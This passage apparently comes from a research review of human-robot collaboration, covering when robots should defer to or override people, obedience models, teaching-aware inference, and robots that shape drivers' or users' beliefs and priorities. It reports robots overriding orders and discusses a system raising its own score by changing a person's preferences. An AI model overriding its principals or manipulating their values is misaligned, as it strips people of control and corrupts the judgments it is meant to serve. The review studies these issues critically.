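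Two more recent experiments studied related questions. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people rely more on a robot that seems to understand human values. Seventeen students and researchers chose the better of two words for each of a set of images, heard the opinions of two talking robot heads, and then decided whether to change their answer. Between rounds, the robots described other pictures. One related them to human experience, for example saying how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, while the other commented on features such as the colours.

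Participants noticed the difference, looked more at the first robot and rated it as more loyal. Their choices showed no clear preference for following it, though a study of 17 people could easily have missed one. Both robots followed a script and learned nothing about the participants' own values. The result suggests that talking about values can improve the impression a robot makes without giving it much influence over people's decisions.

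In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), participants repeatedly encountered a robot in a task where one of them had to yield. One version of the robot yielded predictably, one tried to get the person to yield, and one adapted its behaviour to balance trust against influence. The yielding robot earned the most trust, with a median rating of 5, compared with 3 for the adapting robot and 2 for the one that tried to get people to yield. People were also more comfortable with the yielding robot. But over repeated encounters they learned that it would always yield, and increasingly took advantage of it.

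## Does following the human's objective improve the team's results?

The Michigan experiments found no significant difference in performance between the designs, but they scored each mission by the participant's own stated weights. Such a score cannot show whether someone's priorities are bad for the job. To find out whether following a person helps the team, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on that person's priorities, such as waiting time, a company's profit, or a choice the researchers define as better.

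### The bottle the person did not choose

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, had 51 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles on a table. Each participant said which bottle the robot should pick up first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice. This imitates cases where the robot has information the person lacks, for example that one bottle is heavier and should go into the bin first.

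The joystick did not move the arm directly. The robot read the person's input and decided each movement itself. Participants did the task three times, each with one of three robots:

- The fixed robot always went to the better bottle and ignored the joystick.
- The follower inferred which bottle the person wanted and helped them reach it.
- The mutually adaptive robot estimated the person's goal and also their adaptability, the probability that they would switch to the robot's goal after seeing where it was heading. It led people who seemed willing to switch and followed those who insisted.

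The follower corresponds to the Michigan adaptive learner. The mutually adaptive robot is more like the non-adaptive learner, because it learns about the person but keeps its own ranking of the bottles.

Of the 17 people who worked with the follower robot, 15 chose the worse bottle in all three trials. Of the 16 who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 12 chose the better bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the final trial. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

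The researchers scored each trial as 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other. The fixed robot had the best scores, the mutually adaptive robot came second and the follower came last. The overall difference was significant (Kruskal–Wallis χ²(2) = 39.84, p < 0.001), as were the differences between the fixed and mutually adaptive robots (U = 28.5, p < 0.001) and between the mutually adaptive robot and the follower (U = 49.5, p = 0.001).

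Trust showed the opposite pattern. Both trust (F(2,48) = 8.370, p = 0.001) and participants' ratings of how well they and the robot collaborated (F(2,48) = 9.552, p < 0.001) differed across the three groups. People trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than the fixed one (p = 0.010) and rated the collaboration higher (p = 0.017). The mutually adaptive robot's average trust rating was 3.94 out of 5. The follower robot's was higher, but not significantly.

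The follower performed poorly because of how the experiment was designed. The better bottle was always the one the participant had not chosen, so a robot that did what people wanted was bound to score badly, and the fixed robot was bound to get the maximum. If the researchers had made each participant's chosen bottle the better one, the follower would have scored close to the maximum. The experiment therefore can't show how often people's goals are worse than the robot's. The scores also differ by at most one point in 11, so the small p-values reflect how consistently people behaved, not how much the team gained.

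The experiment shows that many people will give up their first choice when a robot acts against it, and that they can still trust the robot afterwards. The choice was probably easy to give up, because the bottles stood in symmetrical positions and it mattered little which went first. Someone who thinks the robot is about to put a soldier in danger may be much less willing to give way.

The trust results also need some caution. The researchers warned people in the follower and mutually adaptive groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they did not warn the group with the fixed robot. Some people in the fixed-robot group may have thought the robot was broken, which would have lowered their trust for a reason unrelated to its goals. The warning does not affect the comparison between the follower and mutually adaptive robots, but with 16 and 17 people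 in those groups, the study could have missed a real advantage in trust for the follower.

### The price of disagreement

Since only the robot's movements affect the result in this task, a robot that maximised the bottle scores alone would ignore the joystick. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty to its reward at every step before it reaches a bottle:

reward at this step = −0.32 × (probability that the robot seems to be heading for a bottle the person doesn't want)

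The probability is the robot's estimate of how its movements look to the person. Turning towards the unwanted bottle carries almost the full penalty of 0.32. Moving straight ahead suits both bottles equally, so the penalty is only 0.16. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' example in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, the robot starts by moving straight ahead to see whether the person keeps pushing towards their own bottle. This lets it learn about the person's adaptability with about half the penalty of open disagreement.

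The better bottle is worth one extra point, which pays for about three steps of open disagreement. If a person switches with probability 0.5 at each step, the robot can expect two such steps, at a cost of 0.64, so leading is worthwhile. If the probability is 0.25, it can expect four steps, at a cost of 1.28, and it should follow. (This ignores discounting and the option of giving up partway.)

In simulations, the robot sometimes reached the better bottle even with a person who would never switch. The person pushed straight ahead at first, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, it was so close to the better bottle that turning back was not worth it.

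The penalty stands in for the damage that disagreement does to trust. The researchers chose its value, 0.32, without measuring that damage in the experiment. Without the penalty, the mutually adaptive robot would behave like the fixed one. If the designers set adaptability to zero and gave both bottles the same reward, it would become the follower. Its place between the two therefore depends on a number the designer has to choose, whereas in the Michigan planner the value of trust follows from the model.

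In some tasks, disagreement hinders the team even without an added penalty. If a person and a robot carry a table and push in opposite directions with equal force, the table doesn't move. A robot that tries to finish quickly will therefore give way to a stubborn partner. Nikolaidis and colleagues report that, in joint carrying and in a social navigation task, teams also performed better with mutual adaptation than when the robot simply followed the person, with similar trust ratings.

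### Swapping roles

In many jobs, the person's way of working is as good as any other. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the example of assembly work, where tolerances and completion times are well defined but mechanics decide many of the details themselves. If a robot follows a mechanic's preferences on these details, the team's results suffer little, and the mechanic can predict what the robot will do next.

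In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tested a way for a robot to learn such preferences. They borrowed the method from human teams, whose members sometimes train by swapping jobs. They recruited 36 people at MIT for the task described earlier, in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Participants first described how they liked to do the job. The researchers then started the robot with a clearly different plan, so that it had something to learn.

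One group cross-trained with a virtual robot. In the first half of each round, the person placed screws and the robot drilled, and the robot updated its predictions of what the person would do next. They then swapped roles. Whenever the person drilled a screw in a certain situation, the robot increased the reward it assigned to that action there:

new R(s, a) = old R(s, a) + r

Here s is the situation, a is the action and r is a fixed amount, large enough to change the robot's plan. The other group always placed the screws and trained the robot with a standard reinforcement learning method, rating each of its actions as good, neutral or bad.

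After training, everyone worked with a real robot. For people who had cross-trained, the robot's plan matched their preferences for 96% of the drilling actions, compared with 75% for the other group (p < 0.01). The cross-trained group also agreed more strongly that they trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time (3.84 versus 2.82 out of 5, p < 0.01).

Nikolaidis and Shah compared how smoothly the teams worked by looking at the 20 participants who liked to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one.

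| Average time during the task | Cross-training | Rating the robot's actions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and robot moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s | 0.02 |
| Person waiting for the robot | 7.19 s | 10.17 s | 0.04 |
| Robot waiting for the person | 4.61 s | 9.22 s | 0.04 |

People who cross-trained spent 71% more time moving at the same time as the robot. The paper also reports that they spent 41% less time waiting, but its averages give a reduction of 29%. The other group waited 41% longer, which is probably where the figure comes from.

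These measures don't depend on the person's reward weights, but a team that waits less doesn't necessarily finish sooner. Nikolaidis and Shah left completion time for later work because it depended largely on the strategy each person preferred. Cross-training could therefore make a team very fluent at carrying out a slow plan. For example, someone who wants every screw placed before drilling starts will probably finish late however well the robot follows.

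Both groups' robots also tried to learn what the person wanted, and neither kept a plan of its own. The study is good evidence that a robot that follows a person's preferences should learn them accurately, but it didn't test whether the robot should follow them. Swapping roles may also have taught the participants something about drilling, so part of the benefit could have come from their learning to work around the robot.

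The box-refinishing task, in which the robot infers what type of worker it has and positions the box accordingly, provides some evidence on completion time. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation*, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that people finished faster with this robot than when they specified its actions by hand, at least when the robot had to move into complex positions. Here, too, the comparison was with a slower way of getting what the person wanted.

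Nikolaidis and Shah give another reason to follow a plan that isn't quite the best. They cite research on human teams in which members with similar ideas of the task performed better than members whose ideas were more accurate but less alike. When two partners act at the same time, each has to anticipate the other, so a better plan that only one of them knows can cause delays. This argument is weaker in the Michigan search task, where the person and the recommender take turns and the person always knows the advice.

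### Following orders or following preferences

People also make choices that don't serve their own goals, so a robot that has learned those goals could help by refusing an order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

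In their model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both have the same reward function, but only the person knows its weights. The person usually gives the best order and sometimes slips, as in the softmax rule. An obedient robot follows every order. The alternative is a robot that infers the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under its estimate. Milli and colleagues call the difference in results the autonomy advantage:

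autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's action − expected reward of the ordered action

They judge both actions by the person's true reward function. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that one step doesn't affect the next.

A robot that uses the mean of its posterior provably never has a negative autonomy advantage, as long as its model of the person is right. The robot always has the option to obey, so choosing the action with the highest expected reward, given all the person's orders, cannot do worse on average than obeying. If the person never makes mistakes, the latest order is best under every reward function that fits their past orders, so the robot obeys. If the person does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns their reward weights well enough to override only the mistaken orders.

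Suppose the erratic person from the earlier example, with a health weight of 0.8 and a κ of 0.2, gives orders in the search task instead of receiving advice. At sites where the chance of a threat is 70%, they order the use of the armoured robot 67% of the time. Scored by the person's own weights, an obedient robot would lose an average of 3.2 points at each such site, while one that had learned what they cared about would lose 2.0. With a more reliable person, whose κ is 1, the learning robot's advantage would shrink from 1.2 points to about 0.1.

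Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The robot eventually gained more from disobeying people who were less rational, but it took longer to learn from them because their orders were noisier evidence of what they wanted.

This result supports adopting a person's reward function rather than copying their choices. It also suggests that an adaptive learner could improve results in the Michigan task by recommending the action that best fits the person's priorities at sites where the person would otherwise choose a worse one. Bhat and colleagues think that their adaptive learner mostly recommended what participants were about to do anyway, which would leave little room for this improvement. Since the standard is the person's own reward function, the theorem offers no protection against bad priorities, which the robot would pursue more efficiently than the person could.

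### When the robot wrongly thinks it knows better

The guarantee depends on a correct model of the person, and Milli and colleagues show the effects of an incorrect one. They mostly study a robot that uses maximum likelihood, so it chooses the weights that make the person's past orders most probable and ignores any prior.

This robot tolerates a wrong assumption about how rational the person is, because the error changes only the scale of its estimated weights, as in Skalse and Abate's result. The same error can mislead the posterior-mean robot, which performs best when the model is correct, because the assumed noise determines how much weight it gives the person's orders relative to its prior.

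Leaving something out of the reward function is more serious. Suppose the armoured robot uses scarce fuel, and the person orders it to stay behind because the tank is nearly empty. If a robot's reward function includes only health and time, it will classify the order as dangerous and inconsistent with the person's earlier choices. It will then treat the order as a mistake and send the armoured robot in, using the last of the fuel.

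In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features that mattered to the person, a robot missing some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but it still did better than an obedient robot and eventually gained the full advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who are unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few. In the search task, though, a longer list would slow the robot's learning.

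Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should obey a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one, because it has no other orders to compare it with. But if three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of two features, no weights make the middle action better than both of the others, so a robot that models only those two features will treat an order for the middle action as a mistake. If people keep giving orders like this, they probably care about a feature the robot's model lacks.

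In the test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates what share of them it would have followed if each had been the only order. If the share is well below 100%, it continues to obey. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. By contrast, when Bobu and colleagues' robot can't explain a person's behaviour, it learns less from that person but still acts on its own estimate of what they want.

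No people took part in this research, and the simulated person gives the same kinds of orders however often the robot ignores them. A real person might lose trust or turn the robot off, so the theorem overstates the benefit of disobedience when the robot needs continued cooperation. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, though they think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey.

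### Overridden advice at work

Some companies have measured, by their own standards, what happens when employees override an algorithm. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged products to remove from particular stores, but merchants could choose to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

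The merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, who cite the experiment to motivate their work on planning for partial adherence. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

But the effect depended on the product. Overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants have more of an information advantage when the tool has little sales history, and that their judgement adds less for established products, where the tool has plenty of data.

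The tool did not learn the merchants' priorities, so the experiment didn't test an adaptive learner, but it illustrates the risk of using one. A tool that inferred a reward function from these overrides and adopted it would recommend keeping more of the products that merchants wanted to keep. The merchants would accept more of its advice and probably trust it more, but the retailer could go on losing the same profit. Such a tool might also mistake the merchants' beliefs about future sales for preferences, as the Michigan robot does with a person who thinks the drone understates the danger. Letting merchants decide about growing products and following the tool for the others would probably work better than letting either one decide about every product.

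Frequent overriding is weak evidence that people know better than the machine. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model in which someone learns how accurate a machine is only when they act, for example by taking a biopsy. Even a rational person may then never learn how accurate it is, and may overrule it indefinitely. They also cite a study of doctors who regrouped their work to do similar tasks together, which spared them the effort of switching but may have reduced their productivity in the long run. A scheduling system that learned and adopted this preference would make the habit harder to notice.

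Workers at the warehouses of the Alibaba Group, a Chinese online retailer, overrode the packing algorithm much less often, on 5.8% of packages. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, attribute these overrides to two causes. Some workers had better information than the algorithm, which didn't account for items that fold or compress, so they could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box than it recommended. Others couldn't carry out the instructions precisely or didn't want to, and often took a larger box.

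The adjusted advice described earlier addressed the second cause and cut packing time by 4.5% for the packages it targeted. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, workers moved 29.5% to a larger box under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one.

This is the best field evidence here for a system that learns about people without adopting their goals. The algorithm still optimised for efficient packing, but it stopped giving instructions that workers were unlikely to follow. The result contrasts with the Michigan experiments, where learning people's reward weights only to predict their behaviour brought no clear benefit. One difference is that an ignored packing instruction wastes time, so better predictions help immediately, whereas the Michigan robot could use its predictions only to protect its influence at later sites.

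The new algorithm reduced packing time, but it may also have increased the cost of material and space, which packing time does not include. With the old algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new algorithm recommended larger boxes for these packages too, some orders would have gone out in bigger boxes than they needed.

### When should the robot defer?

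The bottle experiment did not account for the robot being wrong about which bottle is better. Suppose the robot is right with probability q, and the better bottle is always worth one extra point. Leading the person to the robot's choice then gains an average of 2q − 1 points, before subtracting the penalty for disagreement. At 0.32 points per step, one step of open disagreement is worthwhile only if the robot is at least 66% sure. Two steps require 82%, and three require 98%. A robot that is only slightly better informed than its partner should therefore give way quickly, and one that is less informed should give way immediately.

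How sure the robot can be depends on what the disagreement is about. A robot that has weighed both bottles has good reason to lead someone who can only see them. The packing algorithm had no such advantage over a worker who could feel that a coat would fold, and neither did the retailer's tool when the product was new. Deferring in these cases brings in information that the system lacks. A robot should also defer when someone's orders make no sense under any goal in its model, since this often means that the model is incomplete. When several plans are about equally good and the partners have to move together, as in the screw task, following the person sacrifices little performance and makes the robot easier to work with.

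Deferring to the person does harm when their choice rests on a mistake the robot could have corrected, or when their priorities conflict with the standard by which the job is judged. More information can correct a mistake but may not resolve a conflict over priorities. A retailer can reasonably judge its merchants by its own measure of profit. In the search task, however, nobody has established a better set of weights than the participant's, so the robot has little basis for overruling the participant on how much a soldier's health is worth.

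The robot often can't tell whether a person's actions reflect a mistake or a priority. In the bottle experiment, it couldn't explain why it favoured the other bottle, so it could only pull towards that bottle and see whether the person gave in. If it could say that one bottle was too heavy to go in last, people who hadn't known this could change their minds without a struggle. The robot would then have better grounds for following anyone who still insisted.

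## What changes when the person reacts to being learned from?

The Michigan robot treats each choice as a sign of what the person wants, and assumes that what they want never changes. Both assumptions can fail because of the robot. Someone who knows that it is learning may choose an action to teach the robot something, and someone who works with it for long enough may come to want something different.

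### Acting well can be poor teaching

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as part of a game in which the human and the robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Neither is rewarded for teaching or learning itself, but the human has a reason to teach because a robot that has learned what the human wants is more useful.

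In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so a staple is worth slightly more. The robot starts with every value of θ equally likely and assumes, as standard inverse reinforcement learning does, that the human acts as if working alone.

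| The human makes | Worth | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is somewhere below 0.5 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is exactly 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

By making one of each item instead of two staples, the human gives up 0.02 in immediate reward but teaches the robot better, and gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. When both players take this teaching effect into account, the human's best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

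People in the search task may also be tempted to act against their own preferences to teach the robot. Suppose someone with a health weight of 0.7 reaches a site with a 40% chance of a threat, and the robot advises going in unprotected. By their own weights, following the advice is slightly better, with an expected loss of 2.8 against 3.0 for refusing. But if they refused, the robot could infer that they are cautious and give better advice at more dangerous sites. The Michigan robot would treat the refusal as a sincere choice and overestimate their health weight. With κ at 1, it would count the refusal as evidence for a weight of 0.9 over the true 0.7 by about 2 to 1. Participants had little reason to teach the robot because they did not know which design they were working with, but someone who had bought a learning robot would have more reason to do so.

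Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against taking "adopting" a person's reward function too literally. A robot that watches people make coffee every morning should learn to help them make it, not to obtain coffee for itself. The Michigan adaptive learner avoids this confusion because its reward function is based on the soldier's health and the mission's time.

### A robot that expects to be taught

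If people teach, the robot can learn more by expecting it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call the human pedagogic when they choose actions with the robot's learning in mind, and the robot pragmatic when it interprets them that way. Their likelihood is a softmax rule with one addition:

P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(κ Q(a, θ, b))

Here b is the robot's current belief about the goal θ, and Q is the total reward the team can expect if the human takes action a. An action that corrects a wrong belief can therefore have a high Q even if it does nothing else for the task.

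In one example, the human wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot expects a salad. On the second turn, the human waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot, which assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the goal, fails to work out what the human wants. A pragmatic robot sees the same action, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

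With four possible recipes and κ at 5, the pragmatic team cooked the right meal 97% of the time in simulation, compared with 46% for the standard method. With κ at 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because the robot can learn little from such noisy choices, however it interprets them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar gap in another set of cooking problems, where the standard method failed up to half the time and the teaching pair always succeeded. In all these experiments, the human was a program that taught exactly as the robot expected.

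The two partners also need a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human with a red button and a blue button. Pressing blue could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one". Mathematically, either meaning works equally well as long as both partners use it, but people tend to settle on the obvious one.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a literal robot leaves the human no way to correct it. The partners have stacked two blocks and will add one each, with the human going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants A has to start at the side. Someone who wants B could start in either place, so the literal robot assumes they choose each half the time. If the robot begins with a 20% belief in A, a block at the side raises that only to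 33%, so it completes B, as it also does if the human starts on top.

A pragmatic robot also reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top, since that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Teaching does not slow the work in this task, because each shape has an efficient first move that identifies it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in tasks of this kind, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result.

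### When the person is not teaching

A pragmatic robot can see a message in an action when the person didn't intend one. The table shows the chance of building the wrong shape when 20% of people want A and the robot knows this. People who want B and are not teaching start at the side half the time.

| | The person teaches | The person does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 0% | 40% |

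The pragmatic robot therefore does better only if more than half of its partners teach.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot with a teaching human never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. Their proof assumes only that each robot responds as well as possible to the human it expects, and that a human who teaches the literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't.

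They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or cost two points. Some played only for their own score. Others knew a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. Each robot had to work out which colours were safe. As expected, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who played for themselves. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant.

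Differences between people explain part of the result. The teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot lost only about ten percentage points of accuracy, too few to fully explain the result. Giving the robot a more accurate model of the teachers didn't help either. They show that a model can be better at predicting people's actions but worse for inferring their goals, because it may only be better at predicting an action that already reveals the goal. Even if the Michigan robot predicted acceptance well, that would not prove it had learned the right health weight.

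Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, however well its model fits them. In the block task, someone who discovers the convention can get either shape from a pragmatic robot, but can never get shape A from a literal one. This is a good argument for using a pragmatic robot in long collaborations, where people have time to discover how it interprets them. For a first encounter, Milli and Dragan's advice to interpret people literally seems safer. The block study had no human participants, so nobody has tested how quickly people would discover the convention.

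### Knowing what the robot has learned

To teach a robot well, a person needs to know what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that the human can work this out, and Li and colleagues try to relax that assumption. Their simulated human keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief. After every turn, the method updates each guess as the robot would update its belief, then favours the guesses that best explain the robot's last action.

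In simulated cooking and navigation tasks, this method brought the robot's estimate closer to the human's true preferences than three alternatives did. But it only partly relaxes the assumption that the human knows the robot's belief. When the robot plans, it still uses its actual belief in place of the human's guess about that belief.

Li and colleagues also varied the human's rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the human chooses the better action. With a coefficient of 10, the human's guess about the robot's belief matched that belief after about 80 steps. With a coefficient of 1, it took about 260 steps, far more than the 40 choices in a Michigan mission. Yet the robot ended up more confident of the human's true preference at a coefficient of 5 than at 10. The human's guess about the robot's belief can therefore be right while the robot is still unsure or wrong about what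 the human wants.

The robot could also just tell the person. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, had 135 people each command three robot scouts looking for a safe path across a map. The scouts had to balance saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Each participant received percentage weights for these goals, which the scouts could not see. In every round, each scout proposed a move and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts learned from how well the accepted moves fitted each possible set of weights, and from why a helpful teacher would have given that feedback rather than different feedback.

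One group saw only the proposals. A second also saw a brief explanation, a sentence on the benefit of each move. A third saw a full explanation, which added the move's drawbacks and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. By the end, the correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking was 0.2 with no explanation, 0.4 with the brief one and 0.5 with the full one. Ignoring ties, that means the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order. The difference between the brief and full explanations was not significant.

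The amount of detail in explanations mattered more for people's learning about the robot scouts than for the scouts' learning about people. People who saw full explanations were the best at judging the scouts' current priorities. Those who saw only proposals were no better at this by the end than at the start, so watching the scouts act had taught them very little about those priorities.

All three groups had scouts that expected teaching, so the experiment supports giving explanations but does not show that expecting teaching helps. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination, and they left the effect on task performance for later work. They also assigned participants their priorities, so nobody had to discover or defend their own. Still, the result suggests a simple addition to the Michigan task, in which the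 recommender would display its current estimate of the person's health weight and let them correct it.

### When the person's priorities change

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning lets the human teach, but its reward parameters are static by definition. The Michigan model also treats them as static. In the University of Michigan's announcement, Shreyas Bhat, who led the study, called dropping this assumption the next step. The announcement gives the example of someone who takes more risks when little time remains. That person's values may not have changed, because anyone who wants to finish before a deadline will hurry as it approaches. A reward function that included the deadline could explain both the early caution and the late risks.

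If the person's priorities really changed, the robot would take longer to correct its estimate the more it had already learned. In the earlier example, where the health weight fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the person had to refuse the armoured robot three times to outweigh one refusal of risky advice, and would have to refuse it five times to outweigh two.

A robot that allowed for change would first adjust its belief before each choice. With a 5% chance of a switch between sites, the adjustment is:

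new P(0.7) = 0.95 × old P(0.7) + 0.05 × old P(0.3)

The odds the robot assigns to its best guess about the person's priorities can then never exceed 19 to 1, or 95%, before a choice, and two refusals of the armoured robot are enough to reverse them. The drawback is that this limit also applies to someone whose priorities are stable. The designer also has to choose how often to assume that people's priorities change.

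Other robots already allow for some change in the person, including the adaptive car that Natarajan and colleagues tested and the cooking robot that detects a switch of recipe. But they treat the change as unrelated to what the robot does. Suppose the robot's advice makes a cautious person less cautious. A model with fixed weights will estimate that the person never cared much about health, while one that allows random changes will track the shift but not link it to the advice.

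*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models the robot's influence on the person. A person and a robot clear a table three times, scoring a point for each object in a bin. The robot knows the true payoffs. The person starts with mistaken beliefs about them and, each time the robot tries an action, has a 90% chance of learning the true payoffs for that action.

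The robot cannot lift the farther of two bottles unless the person first empties the water from it. If the robot tries for both bottles, the team scores 4 if the person has emptied the farther one and 0 otherwise. The best plan is to try for both immediately and fail, because the person will probably have emptied the bottle by the next attempt. This plan has an expected total of 7.6 points over three rounds, compared with 6.8 if the robot sticks to the nearer bottle and 6 if it does nothing.

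In an experiment with 60 people, teams with this robot scored 42% more than teams whose robot assumed that one failure would teach people everything. The advantage was 52% when the robot received reports of what people had learned. The comparison robot began with the nearer bottle, and many of its partners still hadn't realised that the farther one was too heavy. The study did not test a robot that just told people to empty the bottle, though this could have saved the first round as well.

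The person wants a clear table throughout and learns what the robot can lift, so in ordinary terms their beliefs change, although the equations represent this as a change in their reward function. The failure is genuine, unlike the staged failures described earlier, so a person who knew why the robot had tried would learn the same lesson.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) deals with changes in preferences themselves. It extends the Markov decision process so that an AI system's action can alter the person's reward function as well as the state of the world:

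P(next state, next reward parameters | state, reward parameters, action)

The planner can then predict how its actions will change what the person wants, but it still needs a rule for which version of the person's preferences should count.

### A car that manages what drivers expect

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, from July 2026, describes a controller that plans for a partner whose priorities change in response to its behaviour. The controller drives an automated car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. It estimates how much the driver currently cares about making progress and about avoiding a collision, priorities that can change within seconds. It also estimates the driver's belief about whether the car will give way, which changes more slowly. A driver who expects the car to give way puts more weight on progress and closes the gap.

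The car infers the fast variable from the driver's actions. For the slow one, it also uses the gap between the cars and how quickly that gap is closing. It then chooses manoeuvres partly for their effect on the driver's belief:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

As the driver becomes more certain what the car will do, the influence cost rises and the trust cost falls. With the published settings, the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is 0.93 when the driver thinks the car is equally likely to yield or push in. When the driver is 90% sure it will yield, the costs are 0.39 and 0.20. A separate limit on risk rules out manoeuvres that are likely to cause a collision.

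The adaptive version switches β between 0 and 1. It starts influencing the driver when fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or when the driver seems to expect it to yield. Otherwise, it goes back to building trust.

Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive against the adaptive car and two versions fixed at the extremes, trust-building and influence-only, for 20 merges each. The adaptive car held drivers back significantly more than the trust-building car, but there was no significant difference in this between the adaptive and influence-only cars. People trusted the adaptive car less than the trust-building one and more than the influence-only one. They also found it harder to anticipate than the trust-building car, with median ratings of 4 and 6 out of 7, respectively. Median discomfort was 5 with both the adaptive and influence-only cars.

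In simulation, a car that was assertive but predictable held drivers back no better than one that yielded. This is only weak evidence that unpredictability is what holds drivers back, because the researchers had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when sure, which largely built in the result. They did not test a predictably assertive car with people. If drivers learned to give way to such a car, it might keep its place in traffic without confusing anyone.

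### Whose objective is it once the robot has helped to form it?

A driver who can't tell what the car will do slows down, and so appears to care a great deal about safety. If a robot inferred reward weights from this behaviour and adopted them, it would be acting on caution that it had caused. The BAIT car has its own goal and isn't meant to serve the driver's, but an adaptive learner is meant to serve its partner's goal.

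There is a reasonable case for letting the robot shape what people want. Few participants in the search task can have decided beforehand how many seconds a point of a soldier's health was worth. They may have to form that preference by searching buildings and seeing what happens, and any recommender will affect what they see. A robot that avoided all influence would also leave its partner's mistakes uncorrected. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation*, Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that a robot with information its partner lacks should guide the partner towards a better way of working instead of always following. Their bottle experiment showed that many people accept such guidance without losing trust.

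A robot scored by the person's weights at the end of a mission could raise its score by changing those weights. Suppose a mission ends with 30% of health and 70% of time remaining. Under the Michigan rule, it scores 38 if the person's health weight is 0.8 and 58 if it is 0.3. Persuading the person to move from the first weight to the second would gain the robot 20 points without saving any time or health. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward this kind of questionable influence. Trust ratings would not reveal it, because by then the person would sincerely approve of the robot's advice.

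Judging the robot by the person's original weights removes that incentive, but it also ignores anything the person has learned since. Someone who discovers after ten sites that delays matter more than they thought has good reason to want different advice. The robot's influence is easiest to defend when it works through true information and would still work if the person knew its purpose. Trying to lift the full bottle meets that standard, but repeating risky advice until it feels normal does not, even if the person ends up content.

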